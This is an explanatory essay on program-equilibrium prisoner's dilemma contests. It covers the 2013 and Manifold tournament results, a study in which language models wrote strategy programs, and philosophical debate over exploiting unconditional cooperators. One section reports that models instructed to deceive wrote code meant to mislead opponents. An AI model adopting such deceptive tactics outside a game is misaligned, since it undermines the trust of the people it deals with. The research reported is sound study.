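Randomness also misled the programs that simulated their opponents. One run of a program that flips a coin is almost no help in predicting its next run, so a simulator could see it cooperate in the simulation, cooperate in return, and meet a defection in the real game. The best reply to a coin-flipper is to defect, which earns 2 points on average, as much as mutual cooperation. One entrant said they would have tested for randomness if they had expected so much of it, but left the test out because they found loops awkward to write in Lisp, the language family that includes Scheme.

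### Who exploited the CooperateBots

A CooperateBot got 2 points from each opponent that cooperated and nothing from the rest, so its average score of 26.1 means about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated. Two of those were the other CooperateBots. Of the remaining 18 entries, about 11 cooperated and about 7 defected or failed to answer. selbram's program always defected against CooperateBots, Sy's defected against all three in the contest itself, and the coin-flippers defected about half the time.

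Quinn's program deliberately spared them. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against the other 17 opponents, in the hope of tricking programs that check how an opponent treats CooperateBot. The average scores show what this cost and what it gained:

| | selbram | Quinn |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the three CooperateBots | 9 | 6 |
| Other opponents that cooperated | 5.1 | 7.0 |
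| Points from the other 17 opponents | 27.2 | 31.1 |
| Total | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Quinn's program gave up three points by cooperating with CooperateBots. But about two more of the other programs cooperated with it, and exploiting each was worth two points. The same policy of cooperating with CooperateBot and then defecting against the program that checks did best against TitForTatBots earlier.

The scores alone don't prove that those two extra cooperators were TitForTatBots, but the field did include such programs. Mennen's announcement gave a TitForTatBot as its example of a valid entry, and one entrant said before the deadline that they had submitted a program with the same rule. BloodyShrimp's program exploited several entries that used simple tests like the one in Mennen's example. BloodyShrimp had expected some entries like these, but not so many.

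If there were two TitForTatBots, a working PrudentBot would have scored three points more than FairBot against the CooperateBots and two fewer against the TitForTatBots. With the standard payoffs used elsewhere, where a missed cooperation loses two points, it would have scored four fewer against the TitForTatBots and finished one point behind FairBot.

### Why reading the code didn't help more

Nobody entered a FairBot. A commenter in the earlier discussion had advised against it because the program would need a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and about the other player's prover.

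Entrants who wanted conditional cooperation used simulation instead. One posted MimicBot, a program with the same design as Oesterheld's simulating FairBot. Another entrant, So8res, recommended MimicBots to everyone still undecided, and accepted that these programs would miss some points by cooperating with CooperateBots.

Three entrants tried to combine this kind of conditional cooperation with something like PrudentBot's refusal to reward unconditional cooperators:

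- selbram took a MimicBot and added a check on whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. The check was supposed to make the program defect against CooperateBots and random programs while cooperating with other MimicBots. It ended up defecting against everyone.
- HonoreDB's program ran each opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise acted as a MimicBot. HonoreDB had found bugs and hastily removed part of the program before submitting it. It averaged 26.4.
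- nshepperd started from a variation on PrudentBot, including the DefectBot test. He then took the test out because exploiting CooperateBots would make programs like TitForTatBot defect. After seeing three CooperateBots in the results, he thought this had probably been a mistake. His program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code, and it averaged 26.6.

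The low scores of the last two therefore reflect how hard it is to program a PrudentBot in a few weeks, and are very weak evidence of how well a working one would do.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that ran it more than once risked exceeding the time limit, as HonoreDB's did. The delay gained Quinn no points, but was meant to take one point from opponents that were going to defect anyway.

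Spite, or hurting an opponent at some loss to oneself, makes sense only when rank matters. Oesterheld guesses that it is a minor problem in simple prisoner's dilemma contests because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but Quinn found a way to do so using the time limit. Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups, with each program playing only against the other group and ranked only within its own, so that no program gains by lowering an opponent's score.

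Some of the result fits the theory. With the contest's payoffs, DefectBot beats FairBot whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. selbram's program, which amounted to a DefectBot, got cooperation from about eight opponents per run. A program that cooperated with those eight would have given up eight points. To make up for it, the program would have needed mutual cooperation with eight of the other twelve, which was hard to achieve with so many random and half-working programs in the field.

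### What the entrants expected

The entrants mostly relied on the public discussion to predict which programs they would face, and their predictions were mostly wrong. selbram expected far more MimicBots than were submitted. BloodyShrimp said that the people writing complicated programs had expected some simple ones, but fewer than there were. Another commenter said, more harshly, that those who tried hard had prepared for others who tried hard and neglected the simple programs that most people submitted.

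One of the people who submitted a CooperateBot had noticed much more interest in the comments in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting anyone. They reasoned that other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. Most opponents did cooperate with it, but it lost so many points against the remaining third or so that it finished well below the average.

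Another CooperateBot came from an entrant who had simulated the contest in Python, using strategies from the discussion. CooperateBot did fairly well in the simulation because many of those strategies checked how an opponent treated CooperateBot. But the strategies people discussed weren't a fair sample of the ones they submitted. The entrant also wanted a baseline for judging the other programs, and didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more complex.

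### The 240-character tournament

A later contest allowed much better guesses. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* was both a tournament and a play-money betting market. Entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each person could submit three, at least two of which had to be public.

Each pair of programs played a repeated game of 1 to 100 rounds, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the organiser divided each result by the number of rounds. A program could read its opponent's code, run it, and see the history of their match. Each program also played a copy of itself.

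Of the 62 submissions, 42 finished. The organiser removed eight before the start, mostly for interfering with shared variables, and another twelve for errors, invalid answers or disrupting the tournament. One of the 42 shut down the tournament whenever it detected that another program was simulating it, which under the rules disqualified the program doing the simulating.

| Program | Score | Points per round |
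|---|---|---|
| Multicore's private program | 85.5 | 2.03 |
| Benjamin Cosman's private program | 80.0 | 1.91 |
| Daniel Filan's private program | 76.7 | 1.83 |
| Tit for tat | 66.2 | 1.58 |
| Average of all 42 | 59.5 | 1.42 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 1.36 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 1.01 |

Multicore's program, much like PrudentBot, tested whether the opponent's cooperation depended on what it faced. Every turn, it simulated the opponent's next three moves, assuming that the opponent saw a defection each time. If the simulated moves were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBots, defected against DefectBots and cooperated with other tit for tat programs.

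In the simulations, the opponent played against tit for tat instead of Multicore's own code, which avoided an endless loop. Multicore also wrote a new simulation function so the program that shut down the tournament couldn't detect it.

The programs in the next two places had prepared responses to particular opponents, much like the lookup table considered at the start. This approach was practical because most of the field was public before entries closed. But nearly a third of the submissions dropped out, so entrants who knew the submissions still didn't know exactly which programs they would face.

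The betting also changed what people submitted. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of his podcast, Filan says he realised too late that he should have written two programs that cooperated only with a likely winner, and then bet on that winner. Another entrant submitted three programs designed to help particular opponents, saying this looked like the best way to make a profit. Multicore benefited from four such programs, but calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without them.

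Manifold hosted a second tournament with three rounds and a limit of 300 characters. The organiser collected entries in waves so that nobody would gain by submitting at the last moment.

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a later proposal for a different contest, argues that submitting programs has proved unworkable because a program complex enough to analyse its opponent is too complex for the opponent to analyse. The 2013 results support this. Multicore's program is a partial exception, though it ran its opponents instead of analysing their code, and it played a repeated game, so it had several moves to predict instead of one.

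### Programs written by language models

Language models can read an opponent's code without running it. In December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well models do this on 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate with a CooperateBot for ten rounds in a row, which is TitForTatBot's test extended to a longer match.

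The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still correct 84% of the time. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness, which had also caused trouble in 2013.

The researchers then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs for both players. Each player had one of the three instructions described earlier (plain, cooperative or deceptive payoff maximisation). The players wrote a new program for each of ten matches, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each match lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the researchers repeated the series of ten matches ten times.

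Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Players told to deceive tried to exploit the opponent most often, and only they regularly wrote code intended to mislead. Players told to be cooperative mostly added defences and sometimes copied the opponent's approach. All three types scored best against the cooperative players, but exploited them only moderately.

The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. With ten rounds to play, a program could respond to the opponent's actual moves, and its author had already seen the opponent's previous program. A program has neither source of information in a single match against a stranger.

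Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, starting from equal shares of the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could reach a stable outcome with either the cooperative type or the deceptive one. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, plain payoff maximisers always took over.

These are shares of instructions to a model, which could write a different program in every match. A cooperative player is therefore not a CooperateBot, and its survival in the equation doesn't mean unconditional cooperation survived.

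### How the fields compare with the three-type mix

CooperateBots were 14% of the entries in the 2013 contest and about 5% of the finishers in the Manifold tournament. Most of the other entries in these two human contests were neither DefectBots nor FairBots.

We can still estimate which three-type mix each field most resembled. In such a mix, only CooperateBots cooperate with a DefectBot, so the rate at which opponents cooperate with DefectBot gives c. CooperateBots and FairBots both cooperate with a CooperateBot, so the rate there gives c + f. The scores of the simplest programs reveal both rates, if selbram's program stands in for DefectBot in 2013:

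| | 2013 contest | Manifold tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' rate of cooperation with CooperateBot | 65% | 50% |
| Opponents' rate of cooperation with DefectBot | 40% | 18% |
| Equivalent share of CooperateBots, c | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Equivalent share of FairBots, f | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Equivalent share of DefectBots, d | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, DefectBot should beat FairBot when c is greater than f. This condition held in 2013, and the two programs that defected most consistently led the reruns. In the Manifold tournament, c was not greater than f, and tit for tat, the nearest thing to a FairBot, beat DefectBot by nine points.

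For 2013, the same shares give a PrudentBot about 41 points, four more than the best entry's average. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every program that cooperated with CooperateBot but not with DefectBot as a FairBot. Some of those programs were probably TitForTatBots, which would have defected against PrudentBot.

The equivalent share of CooperateBots was nearly three times the real share in 2013 and nearly four times in the Manifold tournament. Programs that cooperate by mistake, by chance or because of an irrelevant word in the opponent's code are as exploitable as CooperateBots. For example, the program that came last in 2013 cooperated with code that contained the word "quine" and with code that contained none of "quine", "eval" and "thread". Oesterheld tells Filan he expects perhaps 30% of the programs in such tournaments to do nothing useful.

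Nobody could have calculated these shares before the 2013 contest. The discussion showed which ideas were popular but not how many people would get them to work, and anyone could announce one program and submit another. In the Manifold tournament, a contestant who waited to submit could run most of the other programs before the tournament and measure both rates directly.

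## Arguments over whether unconditional cooperators should be exploited

Three people submitted CooperateBots to the 2013 contest, and each lost two points whenever another program exploited theirs. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs, and they defend this by pointing out that an unconditional cooperator often isn't a person, or anything else whose losses matter to us.

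### The cold virus

In one example, you have a cold and have to decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The example also treats the virus as having a choice, because it could mutate and make you ill enough to need hospital treatment.

| | The virus stays mild (C) | The virus becomes severe (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **You go out (C)** | Your friends catch a cold | Your friends catch it and you go to hospital |
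| **You stay at home (D)** | Nobody else catches it | You go to hospital |

In the example, a person with a cold can help the virus spread by going out, and the virus can benefit the person by staying mild. Becoming severe counts as defection because it gives the virus a small chance of starting a full outbreak from the hospital. Cold viruses almost never become severe, which makes the virus a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

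Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they use it to make a serious point. Many things, from viruses to governments, behave as if they had goals, and one can nearly always imagine them doing something worse. Almost anything could therefore count as a CooperateBot in some prisoner's dilemma. FairBot's rule would require cooperating even with a virus, so it is misleading to picture FairBot as a decent person and CooperateBot as a trusting one.

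The example works because the virus's mildness doesn't depend on what you do, and because you don't care what happens to the virus. Barasz and colleagues accept that you might well negotiate with a virus that could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly. They also accept that if you cared about viruses as much as about your friends' health, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. They add that both considerations apply far more to people than to viruses.

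The example therefore supports exploiting things that don't respond to you or matter to you. The CooperateBots in the 2013 contest didn't respond to anyone, but they belonged to people, so the example may not justify exploiting them.

It also leaves out third parties such as TitForTatBots, which can punish exploitation often enough to cancel the gain.

### Binmore on exploiting bad play

Barasz and colleagues also quote Ken Binmore, who wrote in a 1987 paper that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Binmore compared players without this capacity to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that their play was correct and would have won if their opponents had played correctly too.

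In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player needs no special ability to exploit a cooperator, because defecting is the best choice anyway. Binmore thought cooperating there was irrational, so his remark wasn't a defence of programs like PrudentBot. The remark becomes relevant when programs can read each other and cooperating with some of them scores better than defecting. A program then has to work out which opponents would stop cooperating if it defected. FairBot doesn't do this, and like the bridge expert, it misses points when its opponent makes a mistake.

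Whether CooperateBot is a mistake depends on the population. Against FairBots alone it gets 2, the most any program can get against them. It is a bad choice elsewhere partly because programs like PrudentBot exploit it.

Binmore's principle could also justify exploiting more than CooperateBots. In their list of open problems, Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and is unexploitable. PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot, but this program would defect because JustBot is exploitable. If the program managed to cooperate with FairBot, JustBot would cooperate with it, and the program would score 3 against JustBot, compared with PrudentBot's 2.

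### Whether the payoffs include concern for the other player

Many people feel that exploiting a cooperator is wrong even when they would gain from it. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that the usual story about two prisoners encourages this reaction because it asks people to pretend to be selfish. In that story, testifying takes one year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the partner's. A prisoner who minds a year of the partner's sentence more than half as much as a year of their own will stay silent whatever the partner does, so for that prisoner the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

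The payoffs should already include everything the player cares about. A commenter who taught game theory replied that textbooks and lectures usually explain this correctly, but that students mostly misunderstand it.

To add concern for the opponent to the standard payoffs, suppose a player values each unit the opponent receives as much as w units of their own. Cooperating takes one unit from the player and gives the opponent three, so this player prefers it to defecting when 3w > 1. The last column below shows a player with a narrower concern, who doesn't mind how many points the opponent gets but dislikes betraying a cooperator as much as losing 1.5 units.

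| Outcome | No concern | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | Dislikes betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player defects, opponent cooperates | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, opponent defects | −1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at w = 0.2, but at w = 0.5 cooperating is better whatever the opponent does. The last column is a stag hunt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player and cooperating alone is the worst. If both players have these preferences, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

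These preferences also change which program to submit. Here are the expected scores, with concern included, when c = 0.2, d = 0.3 and f = 0.5:

| Submitted program | No concern | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | Dislikes betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1.1 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| DefectBot | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| FairBot | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot | 1.6 | 1.76 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

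A player with a little sympathy for opponents should still choose PrudentBot. Once w is above one third, PrudentBot does worse than FairBot, but FairBot also does worse than CooperateBot. Someone who cares this much about every opponent's points should cooperate with DefectBots too. FairBot is the best choice for the player in the last column, who doesn't want to betray cooperators or help defectors. People who object to PrudentBot on moral grounds probably hold a view like this.

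The effect of sympathy also depends on whether exploitation lowers the players' combined payoff. With the standard payoffs, exploiting a CooperateBot lowers it from 4 to 2. With the UncertainBot payoffs of 10, 5, 2 and 0, the total is 10 either way, so exploitation only moves points from one player to the other. A player with w = 0.5 would value exploiting the opponent at 10, mutual cooperation at 7.5, mutual defection at 3 and being exploited at 5. These values make the game Chicken, in which, as Philipps notes, mutual defection is the worst outcome. Such a player should still exploit cooperators but should cooperate with defectors.

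Yudkowsky tries to remove any sympathy by describing a game between humanity and an artificial intelligence (AI) that values only paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and both sides want the only substance that can cure it. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and produces two paperclips. If humanity defects while the AI cooperates, humanity saves three billion people and the AI makes no paperclips. Mutual defection saves one billion people and produces one paperclip.

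If the machine were a CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever the humans do, the moral objection would be to cooperating with it, because that would let a billion people die for the sake of two paperclips. If the machine's cooperation depended on the humans' cooperation, however, mutual cooperation would save a billion more people than mutual defection. Yudkowsky noted in the comments that the post didn't recommend defecting.

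### Gauthier's cooperator and Danielson's

David Gauthier wanted a reason for keeping agreements that didn't depend on sympathy. According to McClennen's summary in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* concludes that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing the action with the highest payoff. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means defecting.

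In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson accepted that rational agents could benefit from moral constraint, and built programs to test the idea in tournaments. According to Philipps, Danielson didn't count reciprocity in repeated games as morality, because it is only a way of pursuing later gains. The test was a single game in which the players knew each other's strategies.

Danielson objected that Gauthier's cooperator constrains itself more than it needs to. Its restraint toward a conditional cooperator earns cooperation in return, but it gains nothing by sparing an unconditional cooperator, who would have cooperated anyway. The reciprocal cooperator, like PrudentBot, cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on it.

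Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster. Danielson answered the charge in the book's chapter "A moral monster?". He argued that a society of Gauthier's cooperators supports unconditional cooperators, who in turn sustain the straightforward maximisers that exploit them, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both groups. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in the fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat. The example is credited to Gauthier's *Moral Artifice* (1988), a reply to reviews by Danielson and two others.

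The population argument is weaker than it looks. FairBots can also drive out DefectBots, and in one of the earlier examples they did so while CooperateBots still made up 45% of the population. PrudentBots also protect against CooperateBots becoming common again by chance, but this benefits the whole population, including FairBots that never exploited anyone, and it comes too late to help a player in a single match. That player's only reason to exploit a CooperateBot is the extra unit of payoff.

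Philipps objects on moral grounds that if the rabbits were people, the argument would be a case for getting rid of careless people so that profiteers have no one to cheat, or expelling asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have no one to attack. Philipps also compares it to Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which held that moneylenders who charged extreme rates benefited society by teaching people to look after themselves. Bentham's argument helped persuade German liberals, and the German criminal code of 1871 at first contained no offence of usury.

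The comparison with asylum seekers shows that depriving someone worse of victims isn't enough to justify harming people. It is a weaker objection to exploiting CooperateBots in a programming contest, because anyone who submits a CooperateBot chose to do so and can submit a FairBot next time. The strategy can therefore disappear without driving anyone out.

Gauthier couldn't answer Danielson simply by adding concern for the unconditional cooperator to the payoffs. *Moral Artifice* quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who describes Gauthier's project as an attempt to avoid a morality that depends on affection. Adding enough concern also stops the game from being a prisoner's dilemma, so constraint is no longer needed. To defend sparing the unconditional cooperator, Gauthier needed a reason that would persuade someone who didn't care about them.

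Gauthier's definition of constrained maximisers doesn't settle who deserves cooperation either. Sobel (1996) points out in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* that the definition doesn't require them to exclude even straightforward maximisers from the benefits of cooperation.

Other critics doubt that people could follow either policy. Binmore (2006) rejects the idea, which Gauthier shared, that people can reliably signal what strategy they will follow. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent, but offers a consistent model in which partial transparency leads to conditional cooperation. For example, if one player always copies the opponent and the other always does the opposite, no pair of actions fits both rules. FairBot and PrudentBot avoid this problem because they defect whenever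 they fail to find a proof.

When the other players are people, Danielson's policy needs more information than Gauthier's. Conditional and unconditional cooperators will both cooperate with you, so watching them do so doesn't tell you which would have stopped if you had defected.

### Whether readiness to exploit creates distrust

Philipps offers a reason for sparing unconditional cooperators that doesn't depend on sympathy. Suppose two reciprocal cooperators meet, each willing to cooperate only with a conditional cooperator. If one commits to cooperating first, it becomes an unconditional cooperator, and the other will exploit it. Philipps concludes that readiness to exploit justifies distrust, and that a player might do better to give up some chances to exploit others in order to gain trust.

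Nigel Howard had earlier studied a hierarchy of games in which players choose rules for responding to each other's rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in these games if one player follows what amounts to Danielson's rule and the other copies that player. But nothing determines which player should take which role. Philipps suggests that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what they should do.

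Two PrudentBots don't need this default, because each can prove from the code that the other will cooperate. They can therefore exploit CooperateBots and still cooperate with each other, as long as they can find the proofs.

When they can't, there is a real cost to being complicated. To cooperate with PrudentBot, a FairBot must prove that it passes both of PrudentBot's tests, whereas another FairBot has only one. Suppose a fraction s of the FairBots can verify that an ordinary FairBot cooperates but can't verify PrudentBot. PrudentBot then gets 0 from them instead of 2, and its lead over FairBot becomes

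c(T − R) − sf(R − P),

or c − 2sf with the standard payoffs. In the mix with c = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the lead disappears when one in five FairBots can't verify PrudentBot. In the mix with c = 0.5 and f = 0.2, PrudentBot stays ahead even if none of them can.

With a suitable proof system, PrudentBot's second test adds little to the length of the proof, so FairBots with large proof budgets should still be able to prove that it cooperates with them. The objection is more serious when opponents have small budgets or don't use proofs. For example, nshepperd's 2013 entry crashed when it simulated opponents that ran code themselves, so a program that used simulation for a third-party test would have lost the chance to cooperate with it, even if the test was harmless.

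A program that is easy to verify can still be exploited. CooperateBot is the easiest to verify, and PrudentBot exploits it because its cooperation is so easy to prove.

Philipps adds that a merchant who makes customers bargain loses time, and cites the sociologist Max Weber's account of American department stores, which succeeded partly because customers could rely on low prices without negotiating. A program benefits from exploiting CooperateBots only if it gains more from exploiting them than it loses by identifying them. With the standard payoffs, a program that loses 0.05 units per match to testing its opponents gains overall only if CooperateBots make up more than 5% of them.

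### Defecting against programs that exploit CooperateBots

Someone who wants to protect CooperateBots might submit a program like TitForTatBot, which defects against programs that exploit them and cooperates with all others.

The rule also rejects programs that would otherwise have cooperated, such as PrudentBot. Topper's FDT agents try to exploit Cooperators while cooperating with each other, so the rule would reject them too. When half the opponents are PrudentBots, a program that uses this rule to protect CooperateBots scores one unit less per match than FairBot.

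Philipps describes an even more direct response, a rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. It would lose two units to each PrudentBot, as TitForTatBot does, and another unit to each DefectBot. Philipps thinks such rules could be realistic if they specialised in suppressing particular opponents, but expects them to need support from other rules to survive.

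A player who cares about the owners of CooperateBots could still have a reason to submit a TitForTatBot at a loss. Suppose a yearly contest has 100 entries, including 10 CooperateBots, 20 PrudentBots and 5 TitForTatBots. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 10 units from the CooperateBots and loses 10 to the TitForTatBots, so the two tie. If one FairBot's author submits a sixth TitForTatBot instead, that author loses 40 units in the first contest, but FairBot now scores two units more than PrudentBot. If all 20 PrudentBot authors notice and switch to FairBot the next year, each CooperateBot gains 60 units.

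With only two TitForTatBots in the contest, a third wouldn't change which program scored higher. Its author would lose the same 40 units every year, and PrudentBots would keep exploiting the CooperateBots.
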